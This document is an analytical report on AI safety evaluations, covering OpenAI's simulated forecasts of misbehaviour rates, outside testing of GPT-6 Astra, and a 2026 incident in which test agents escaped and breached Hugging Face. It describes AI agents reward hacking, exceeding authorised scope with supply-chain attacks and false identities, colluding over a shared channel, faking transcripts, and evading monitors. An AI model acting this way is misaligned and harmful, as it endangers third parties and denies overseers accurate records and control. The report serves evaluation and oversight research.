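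*Rates are cases per 100,000 turns.*

In the first row, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation's forecast was almost exact. A forecast of no change would have missed the increase. Williams and colleagues found that the simulation beat the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. When a rate changes little, the earlier rate is already a good forecast, and the simulation adds errors of its own.

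The overall result also depends on the scoring rule. For the formal test, the researchers used a rule based on how improbable each forecast made the real count, instead of the ratio defined above. If a forecast gives a rate of p, and K of N real answers then fail, the penalty is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N. Common behaviours dominate the total under this rule. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead. The verdict therefore rests largely on three or four of the 20 behaviours, though that isn't a reason to drop fabricated facts, which had the highest real rate of all.

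GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts was wrongly registered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7 because of a transcription error, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. The researchers found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, and correcting it turned the simulation's small average advantage over that assumption into a small disadvantage. They also corrected an error that had weakened the difficult prompts. The simulation still beat those prompts for six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but the researchers say this result no longer counts as confirmation. The original forecasts of 6 March did not clearly beat either alternative.

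Summaries of the study describe its weaknesses less fully than the study does. OpenAI's announcement compares the simulation with the previous model's rates only for behaviours that changed a lot, where the simulation did well. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports the 92 per cent figure but does not mention that the simulation had no overall advantage over assuming no change.

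### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for a behaviour first seen in GPT-5.1, in which the model used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means earning credit in training for appearing to do a task in the intended way. Each case does little harm, but users who think the model has consulted a source will trust the answer more than they should.

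OpenAI presents calculator hacking as a success for the method. It was a success in one respect, because the researchers' automated audit found the behaviour when they later simulated the release of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have known about it before launch. It was the only new kind of misalignment they identified in ChatGPT conversations over the whole period.

The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. The simulation predicted that the habit would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but it actually rose to 35.2.

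The researchers separated two possible sources of error. People might have used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2, or the simulation might have reproduced ChatGPT badly, for example by running the model or its tools in a slightly different way. To isolate the second, they took real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.4 write the last answer again. Since the model and the users were the same, any difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation, apart from chance.

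Most of the error in the calculator hacking forecast came from this second source, as did most of the other large errors. With a perfect reproduction of ChatGPT, the largest remaining error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was a difference between the software they used to generate answers and the software that serves the public, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can correct software more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. But the researchers found this explanation after seeing the errors, and only a new set of forecasts can show whether the fix worked.

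Changes in use still matter. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting its instructions to the model. A rate measured in the second and third weeks after launch may therefore not hold in the tenth, so a forecast needs to specify the period it covers.

### Does the simulation look like a test?

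Tests that use old conversations are harder for models to recognise than tests that use invented ones. The researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from ordinary use or an evaluation. It classified 5.38 per cent of real conversations and 5.12 per cent of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9 per cent for every group of conventional tests. Its judgements seemed to depend mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

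Metagaming, or reasoning about graders and oversight, appeared in 0.12 per cent of GPT-5.2's real conversations and 0.076 per cent of simulated ones. In conventional alignment tests, the rate ranged from 62 to 76 per cent. The study shows that GPT-5.2 metagamed no more often in the simulation than in ordinary use, which removes one of the main reasons to expect different behaviour after launch. The Decoder's conclusion that the model "doesn't realize it's being tested" goes slightly further than this evidence.

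### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders cannot repeat the main study, because ChatGPT conversations are private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who both work at OpenAI, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

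The estimates were usually within about a factor of three of the real rate, and 95 per cent were within a factor of 11. That is surprisingly accurate for estimates based on conversations two or three years old, about two-thirds of which had no more than two messages from the user. But if a WildChat estimate is 10 cases per 100,000 turns, the real rate could easily be 3 or 30. An outsider could use such an estimate to tell whether a failure happens once in a thousand turns or once in a million, but not whether it is twice as common in a new model. In the main study, predictions based on WildChat were right about which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

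Sheahan and Carroll report that the estimates' errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours they connect most closely with agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, than for the other behaviours. The same article gives an average error of 3.6 across eight kinds of misalignment, including these six, which is hard to reconcile with the 37-fold difference. The two averages were probably calculated differently, so it would be unwise to multiply the usual factor of three by 37. Larger errors for these behaviours do make sense, though, because people in 2023 were not asking ChatGPT to run long tasks with many tools.

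Outside testers also usually cannot see a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6 to 4.0. The effect was greatest when a model presented a guess as a certainty. The error then roughly tripled, as one would expect, since the doubt often appears only in the reasoning.

With WildChat, a university or government institute could give the same conversations to models from several companies and grade all the answers in the same way. This would avoid many of the differences in set-up that make system cards hard to compare. Sheahan and Carroll tried this on 15 models from four developers, using 10,000 conversations and an OpenAI model to grade the answers. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

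Petri generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, so it is odd that everyday chats produce nearly the same ranking of models. Models that behave well in small matters may also behave well in large ones, or common faults, such as overconfidence and poorly judged refusals, may determine most of Petri's overall score. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. If the second is, neither ranking would reveal much about the rare, severe failures that Petri was built to find.

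They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Switching judges barely changed the ranking, but the second judge was also an OpenAI model. A judge from another company would be a better check. WildChat estimates have been compared with real rates only for OpenAI's models. Anthropic or Google would need to make the same comparison on its own traffic before anyone could read an estimate for Claude or Gemini in the same way.

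### What the simulation leaves out

The main study covers only part of how OpenAI's models are used. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the Codex coding agent, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and everyone who does not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People who opt out may well discuss more sensitive subjects. The study also leaves out many of the products in which a model can take actions. The most serious incidents of summer 2026 involved agents, so even a perfect forecast for ChatGPT could have given no warning of them.

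Williams and colleagues examined agents separately, using about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A new model might delete something if it repeated this work on live systems, so a second language model simulated the computer's responses, as in the later comparison of Astra and Sol. At first, a judge asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

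This tests realism rather than forecasting. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 repeat work done by GPT-5.4 and found similar rates of misbehaviour. They published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but did not compare them in the study with how the model later behaved. Until OpenAI publishes such a comparison, the evidence that simulation can predict behaviour remains much weaker for agents than for chat.

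Another limit is that the new model writes only one answer, in a conversation that the old model helped to create. If the new model flatters people more, they may confide in it more, and a single answer cannot show how the conversation would then change. The researchers report that simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments. Longer simulations also require simulated users, who behave differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared simulated users with people talking to the same models and found significant differences on all six measures of user behaviour. The simulated users also varied too little, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing, where people varied the most.

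Simulated users are improving. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that general-purpose assistants playing the user tend to reveal too much of a task in their first message and then repeat themselves. A specially trained simulator, UserLM-2.0, came closest to the rhythm of real conversations. Developers could now retry longer simulations, starting with emotional reliance, which the single-answer method underestimated by a factor of three.

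The forecasts also depend on an AI grader. Because the same grader measures the rate before and after launch, a forecast can look perfect even if the grader misses half of all lies both times. In its tests of coding agents for the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI measured how well its monitor recognised serious misbehaviour. On 21 real sessions that people had rated as severe, the monitor gave the right rating 97.6 per cent of the time. To imitate a new kind of misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the description of the relevant misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still flagged nearly all the cases but rated fewer than half as severe. Since OpenAI's staff mainly review cases rated severe, they could overlook a new kind of failure even if the monitor had flagged it. Graders that read the chain of thought will also become less reliable if later models reveal less in it, as Astra already does.

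A simulation that finds no failures, like any other test that finds none, cannot rule out rare ones. OpenAI puts the detection limit in these experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably be missing from a simulation of a million, but would happen about a hundred times in a billion. The researchers suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for it afterwards. If testers included risky conversations at 100 times their normal frequency, each failure found in them would count as a hundredth of a case. This works only if testers know which conversations are risky, and it cannot help with dangers that arise from abilities no earlier model had.

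New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to predict. The researchers found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and set their detection limit at roughly 0.003 per cent. A behaviour that common would appear about 20 times in the sample, with about a one in 200 chance of appearing fewer than ten times. But this calculation assumes that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears ten or more times. The main evidence for this is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

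### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI began publishing forecasts before it had finished testing the method. In March, its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534 per cent of the model's answers would comply with its harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000. The study later put the real rate at 63.4 per 100,000. If the card and the study counted violations in the same way, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.4. The revised forecast from April, made with the improved simulation, was 36.5, which was less accurate. One behaviour is little evidence about the revision as a whole, but this example shows why OpenAI should keep its early forecasts on record.

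The GPT-5.5 card, which followed in April, warned that the method was experimental and that its estimates sometimes had "significant biases". It gave most of the rates only in charts, and thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, found the chart about coding agents hard to read. Outsiders need the numbers in a table to check a forecast later.

By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real rates. OpenAI admits this in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and promises to make such checks a priority. When it ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the new simulation, it found no statistically significant change in harassment. The published forecast nevertheless fell by 85 per cent, from 56 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 in the earlier card to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the new one.

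The July card handles this better by forecasting the change from one model to the next, so any fault in the simulation that affects both models equally cancels out. OpenAI expected disallowed sexual content to rise by 40 per cent, from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of turns, and poor responses about mental health to fall by roughly 40 per cent. It found no other significant changes, even though its test would wrongly flag about one in ten unchanged behaviours. The simulation had also become more accurate, with a median error of 1.2 when GPT-5.5 rewrote answers in its own conversations.

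No independent replication of the main study appears to have been published, and one would require a developer's private conversations. OpenAI could still make its forecasts easier to trust by giving an outside auditor a sealed copy of each forecast and the software behind it, then having the auditor run that software on real conversations a month after launch. Later improvements to the simulation would then no longer prevent anyone from checking the old forecasts.

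## What do outside testers add?

Developers can make their results more credible by letting outsiders test the model. How much this helps depends on who chooses the tests, who pays, what the testers can examine and who decides what to publish. Outside testers work under four main arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Who pays | What the testers can examine | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
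| A firm hired by the developer | The firm, within an agreed scope | The developer | The model before release, often for only a few days | The developer in its card, and sometimes the firm |
| A government institute with early access | The institute | Taxpayers | The model before release, sometimes with safeguards off | The institute, and the developer in its card |
| An evaluator embedded in the company | Both sides, by agreement | Depends on the contract | The model and some of the company's internal workings | The evaluator, after the developer has asked for confidential details to be removed |
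| A group that tests released products | The group | The group | Whatever customers can use | The group |

Brundage and colleagues explain that developers usually grant special access through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Some testing firms are covered in the developer's system card and also publish their own accounts. The security firm Irregular, for example, reports its results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security". A firm that needs early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the model's developer, though the thanks are no reason to doubt the results.

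Government institutes depend less on developers for money but still depend on them for access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, helped CAISI's team understand how the product was built. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in it. Its experts at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer the agent was using.

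### The UK institute's tests of Astra

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that AISI designed after several real incidents. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that the intended target relies on. One of the incidents occurred in AISI's own testing. In July 2026, AISI found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs.

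The institute wrote 100 scenarios and ran each five times. Each scenario gave Astra a hard cybersecurity challenge in which its earlier attempts had failed. The instructions listed the networks it was allowed to attack, which did not include the public internet, but Astra seemed to have access to the internet by accident. Other language models were simulating everything outside, so Astra could not harm anyone. The institute switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters OpenAI uses to block this sort of activity, to measure the model's own behaviour.

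Astra tried to get harmful code into open-source software outside the permitted networks in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports these figures, and Souly and colleagues give the same rates as whole numbers. The article describes the attacks as completed, but the count includes cases in which the simulated owners of the software rejected the code. Astra sometimes used false identities to deceive these owners. GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios, so its zero is less certain. Some runs ended while the model was still preparing an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

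### Why the card gives a different figure

The Astra card gives 60 attacks in 499 runs (12 per cent), less than half the rate in AISI's own report. Souly and colleagues explain that the card's figures came from an earlier version of the test, before they made the simulation more realistic.

| Version of the test | Instructions | Runs with an attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, in OpenAI's card | No mention of whether internet access was allowed | 60 of 499 | 12.0% |
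| Earlier, in OpenAI's card | Internet access more explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |
| Later, in AISI's report | Permitted networks listed | Total not given | 29.2% |
| Later, ten scenarios only | Permitted networks listed | 26 of 50 | 52.0% |
| Later, ten scenarios only | Same, plus a sentence putting everything else out of scope | 4 of 49 | 8.2% |

With 100 scenarios and five runs of each, the missing total is probably about 500 runs. A rate of 29.2 per cent would then be 146 attacks. Sol's 6.3 per cent does not match any whole number of attacks out of 500, so its total must have been different.

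The last two rows use the ten scenarios that most often led Astra to attack in early testing, so 52 per cent is not an estimate for the whole set. Those ten scenarios also do not explain the high overall rate. If the 146 attacks include the 26 from those ten, the other 90 scenarios produced 120 attacks in 450 runs, or about 27 per cent.

The rise from 12 to 29 per cent is some evidence against the most reassuring explanation of Astra's behaviour, which is that it attacked only when it recognised that it was in a simulation. If that were true, a more realistic simulation should have produced fewer attacks. But the comparison was not controlled, because the institute changed several things at once, including how the simulator corrected its mistakes, and the card may have counted attacks differently.

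Souly and colleagues still think that Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation may have led to some of the attacks. Astra sometimes gave this suspicion as a justification. However, it could describe the same target as both real and simulated at different points in a single run, and it sometimes attacked targets it had called probably real. It also found errors that did not exist. It once dismissed a file's fingerprint as fake for being one character short of 64, although the fingerprint had all 64 characters.

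In the ten scenarios, Astra requested permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. It always received the same automated reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs. The reply was a poor answer to a request to attack a stranger's software, and a person might have misread it too. But it is the default message in a standard tool for testing agents, and a business that leaves an agent unattended could easily set up something similar. Sol and GPT-5.5 never requested permission, but Astra's requests are an improvement only if someone is there to refuse them.

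### Opposite results from inside and outside

OpenAI and AISI got opposite results when they tested whether Astra respects limits better than Sol. In OpenAI's honeypot test, Sol often attacked a service it had no permission to touch, and Astra never did. OpenAI writes in the card's opening summary that Astra is stronger than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". In AISI's test, Astra broke the limits more than four times as often as Sol. Both testers had switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks, so that can't explain the difference.

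The kind of temptation may explain some of the difference in results. OpenAI planted its trap in the equipment around the challenge, while AISI's scenarios offered a route through unrelated people's software. Astra may have learned to leave the equipment alone without learning a general rule about permission. Ability probably matters too. The headline rate counts only models that got as far as trying to deliver harmful code, and a weaker model might have started down the same path but failed at an earlier step. Sol's lower rate therefore doesn't prove that it was more inclined to follow the rules.

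The card includes AISI's earlier counts but gives no rate for Sol on the same test, so readers could not see that an outside tester ranked the two models in the opposite order. That ranking became public when AISI published its results on 28 September, 25 days after Astra's release. OpenAI's change log for September does not mention the new figures. If AISI had relied on OpenAI to publish its work, the comparison might never have appeared.

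Customers can use the results even though the disagreement is unresolved. Adding one sentence to the instructions cut attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49, so anyone giving an agent access to the internet should state what is off limits. Since four attacks still happened, they should also restrict what the agent can reach.

### How much of the model a tester can reach

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. They describe three levels of access to the model:

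- With black-box access, testers can send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its chain of thought. The developer may also switch off filters or provide a version that does not refuse.
- With grey-box access, they can also see some of what happens inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. This can make measurements less noisy.
- With white-box access, they can examine all of the model's internal activity and train it further to bring out hidden abilities.

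Charnock and colleagues combine these with increasing amounts of information to define three overall access levels, AL1 to AL3. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models with a sudden jump in ability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means. The three levels are an attempt to specify it.

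By these definitions, AISI had black-box access to Astra for the supply-chain test, even though it could read the raw chain of thought and work without the filters. This access was enough to find a serious fault but not its cause. To find out whether Astra attacked because it suspected a simulation, testers could suppress the internal patterns associated with suspicion, which requires white-box access, and run the scenarios again, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

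Limited access can also restrict the comparisons testers make. Apollo Research could read Astra's chain of thought but not Sol's, so it compared how often Astra and the older GPT-5.5 mentioned being tested. Apollo's results in OpenAI's card therefore don't show whether Astra was more suspicious of being tested than Sol, the model it replaced.

Time matters as much as technical access. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some outside assessments last more than 20 working days. With more time, testers can design new tests, repair faulty ones and run them again. In AISI's work on Astra, for example, the attack rate was 12 per cent when OpenAI published the card, and improving the test afterwards more than doubled it.

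Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Testers who can see the model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and design, and a leaked version that doesn't refuse harmful requests could help criminals. Supervising testers also takes staff time and may delay a launch. Charnock and colleagues argue that secure connections, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts could deal with most of these problems, as they do in other industries. These measures seem to be enough for chain-of-thought access and longer tests, which some developers already allow. They may not be enough for full white-box access, because some of the tools that would protect the model are still too slow or cumbersome to use at scale.

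### How far a tester must take the developer's word

Even with complete access to a model, a tester who sees nothing else cannot confirm that customers will receive the same version, that the developer did not train it on similar tests, that the monitoring works as described, or that staff use the model safely inside the company. For example, Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" of Astra but could not check whether it was representative by prompting alone.

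Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an audit depends on the company's word. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, auditors examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they see more confidential information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and assess risks across the whole organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4, so they cannot do so in any current audit.

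These levels measure something different from access. Auditors with white-box access to a model might still have to rely on what the developer says about its training. In its assessment of Mythos 5.2, for example, METR reached its own conclusion but relied partly on Anthropic's results.

Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to withdraw the conclusion automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, an audit of Astra as a chatbot should not reassure anyone about dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI later built on the same model.

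### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators. The terms Apollo agreed with OpenAI in November will give it four months inside the company, compared with the three days it had to test Astra. The extra time is valuable, but it matters more that Apollo will examine how OpenAI trained its models and how they have behaved in internal use. Testers could not settle either question by prompting a finished model, however much time they had.

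The assignment has some features of AAL-2, since Apollo will see confidential information and check claims about more than one product. But because OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, readers may sometimes have to trust Apollo as they now must trust OpenAI. Relying on Apollo is still an improvement, provided it is free to report findings that displease OpenAI.

Embedding could weaken that independence, because evaluators who spend months with a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and some may hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait for a set period before moving between an auditor and a developer. They also want standard terms for audits, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Only a few organisations can do this work, so developers may have little choice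 for now, but those organisations also have few other clients.

### A public tracker

Testers who use only released products don't need anyone's permission. Gray Swan, which had tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection for OpenAI, launched a Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of the results.

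On the benchmark for reward hacking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. The benchmark has 25 scenarios, so if all count equally, each is worth 4 percentage points. The gap between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's is 3.3 points, so a single scenario could account for it. The gap between either company's models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to explain this way.

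Google did much better on prompt injection. Attackers with 15 attempts compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time, the lowest rate in the tracker. They compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model that anyone can download and run, 94.3 per cent of the time. A customer choosing a model to read incoming email would learn more from this comparison than from separate system cards, because one tester ran the benchmark on all the models. Google's two contrasting results also suggest that a single score cannot summarise a developer's safety, though the results come from different Gemini models.

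Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. That removes the most direct form of influence, but the company has commercial ties to the industry it ranks. It has worked with OpenAI on tests for a system card, and it is releasing 12 new safety benchmarks developed with Nvidia. Nvidia's poor prompt injection result is evidence against favouritism in that test. Outsiders could better judge Gray Swan's independence if it published its income from each developer and let another group rerun a sample of its tests. It should also disclose whether any developer saw a benchmark before its model was tested on it, since that could give the model an advantage without anyone altering a score.

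### When agreement is corroboration

Agreement between inside and outside testers is strong evidence only if they would be unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose each tester has a 30 per cent chance of missing a dangerous behaviour. If their reasons for missing it are unrelated, the chance that two testers both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. But suppose there is a 20 per cent chance, s, that the model recognises every tester's methods and hides the behaviour from all of them. Otherwise, each tester has an unrelated chance q of missing it. The chance that n testers all miss it is then

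s + (1 − s)qⁿ

If one tester has a 30 per cent chance of missing the behaviour, q is 12.5 per cent. The chance that two testers both miss it is then about 21 per cent, and the chance that three all miss it is just over 20 per cent. Adding more testers never brings the chance below 20 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a tester with a different method can be more useful than several who repeat the same one.

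Testers have measured Astra's cybersecurity ability in different ways. OpenAI's specialists tested it on a browser and an operating system, and Irregular tested it on a range of real software and hardware. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a third approach, in which AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built a simulated company network without planting a route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

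Three sets of testers using different targets are unlikely to have all mistaken a weak attacker for a strong one, so their results corroborate a large increase in ability since Sol. They do not prove that Astra could defeat a well-defended organisation. AISI's network had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error, which AISI disclosed, also made the test easier than intended by letting the models reach protected services without first breaking into the machines in front of them.

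Outside results can also support a developer's admissions. OpenAI found that Astra could do much more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. In its card, OpenAI cites AISI evaluations suggesting that the length of tasks a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

The agreement that Astra does not sabotage its developer's work is weaker evidence. OpenAI, AISI and Apollo each found little or no sign of sabotage, but all three used simulated work, and Astra often suspects that it is being tested. If it behaves better when it is suspicious, all three results could be too favourable. Apollo's caution about the low rates it found therefore also applies to the combined result.

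Testers may also share tools. AISI ran its supply-chain scenarios on a version of Petri, Anthropic's testing tool, with Claude Opus 5 doing most of the simulation. Sharing tools saves work and makes methods easier to compare, but any unrealistic pattern in the simulator's output will affect the results of everyone who uses it, and models may learn to recognise that pattern. Before counting two results as separate evidence, readers should check whether the testers used different scenarios, simulators and graders, and whether either tester could observe the model in real work. An embedded evaluator with access to records of internal use could do so.

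## What have incidents shown that system cards had not?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their closed environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the breach. METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, published an independent analysis the same day. According to Fortune (2026), the two documents run to 37 and 91 pages. Readers can use them to compare a serious failure closely with what OpenAI had published about its models beforehand.

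### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but the agents could all install software from one shared store.

Agents noticed traces of one another in that store and began leaving messages there. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials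 and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in.

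Together, the agents achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think one agent of similar ability could not have, even running for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, although doing so was likely to ruin their own chance of passing. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks. Testing one agent at a time cannot reveal this kind of behaviour, however well the testers draw out the model's abilities.

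### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents were reward hacking, but they differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI reports that the agents were trying to find solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They base this on the agents' messages and chains of thought, so their conclusion is about the reasons the agents wrote down.

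Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the answer to any task. But they reasoned as if the scorer would read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face for other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

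The investigators' explanation fits the July attack better, because it accounts for agents that carried on after they had their answers. OpenAI's review covers a longer period. In May, during training, an agent had searched Hugging Face for a file missing from its task, so the two explanations may both be right about different events. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers more carefully would stop an agent looking for answers but do little about one trying to fool a scorer.

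The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, and they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Yet of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. They wrote that the board's research would be useful to everyone, and they were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI had trained some of its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that this habit spread to unofficial channels.

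Agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands or results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of their collection. All the cases they saw were small trials, and the agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer, never a human reader. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts it gave the investigators, unless the graders and monitors use different logs. This also matters for system cards because many alignment results depend on an accurate record of what the model did.

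### What the system cards had said

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that had no system card and that only a small number of OpenAI staff used. In its first announcement, OpenAI called it "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested a future product. In August, OpenAI described it as an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and according to the technical report, OpenAI never intended to release it. If so, the model would never have had a system card.

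The remaining 5 per cent or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published Sol's system card on 9 July, one day after agents in the test reached the internet and two days before they broke into Hugging Face. According to the card's summary, Sol and Terra, a cheaper model, "were unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in cybersecurity testing. OpenAI had said the same in an earlier preview of the card.

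The breach does not contradict that statement. The internal model carried out the main chain of attack. One Sol agent reproduced a technique that other agents had developed and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the server blocked its attempts to go further. Another used a stolen credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of data. The card's claim may therefore have been correct about what Sol could do by itself, but readers could not have used it to predict what Sol would do with methods and stolen credentials supplied by hundreds of other agents.

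The card was a better guide to Sol's behaviour. It warned that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user intended, especially under instructions that stressed persistence. In one example, Sol could not read some files, so it searched for hidden credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. As Transformer pointed out at the time, OpenAI deserves credit for publishing such cases. METR had also caught Sol cheating before release, though it was mainly measuring capabilities, not alignment.

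OpenAI qualified its warning by saying that the absolute rates of such behaviour were low, but it had measured those rates on its own staff's coding tasks. The July agents faced impossible tasks, had far more time to reason than OpenAI's products allow and ran without the usual safeguards. A low rate in ordinary work did not rule out a high rate under those conditions, and the card's summary did not make this clear.

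### Behaviour learned in training

After the breach, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that the training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a local copy of a social media site, but the site offered no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted control of the computer, used this to change the time, and received a reward. In another, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but found a way to copy it instead, and was also rewarded.

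Serious unauthorised communication between agents, such as sharing data they should not have shared, became much more common during at least one of the training runs that produced the internal model, though the overall frequency of unauthorised communication stayed about the same. A system card written at release would describe the finished model and might not mention how it came to behave that way. The history suggests that OpenAI could address the problem by looking for rewarded cheating during training, months before release.

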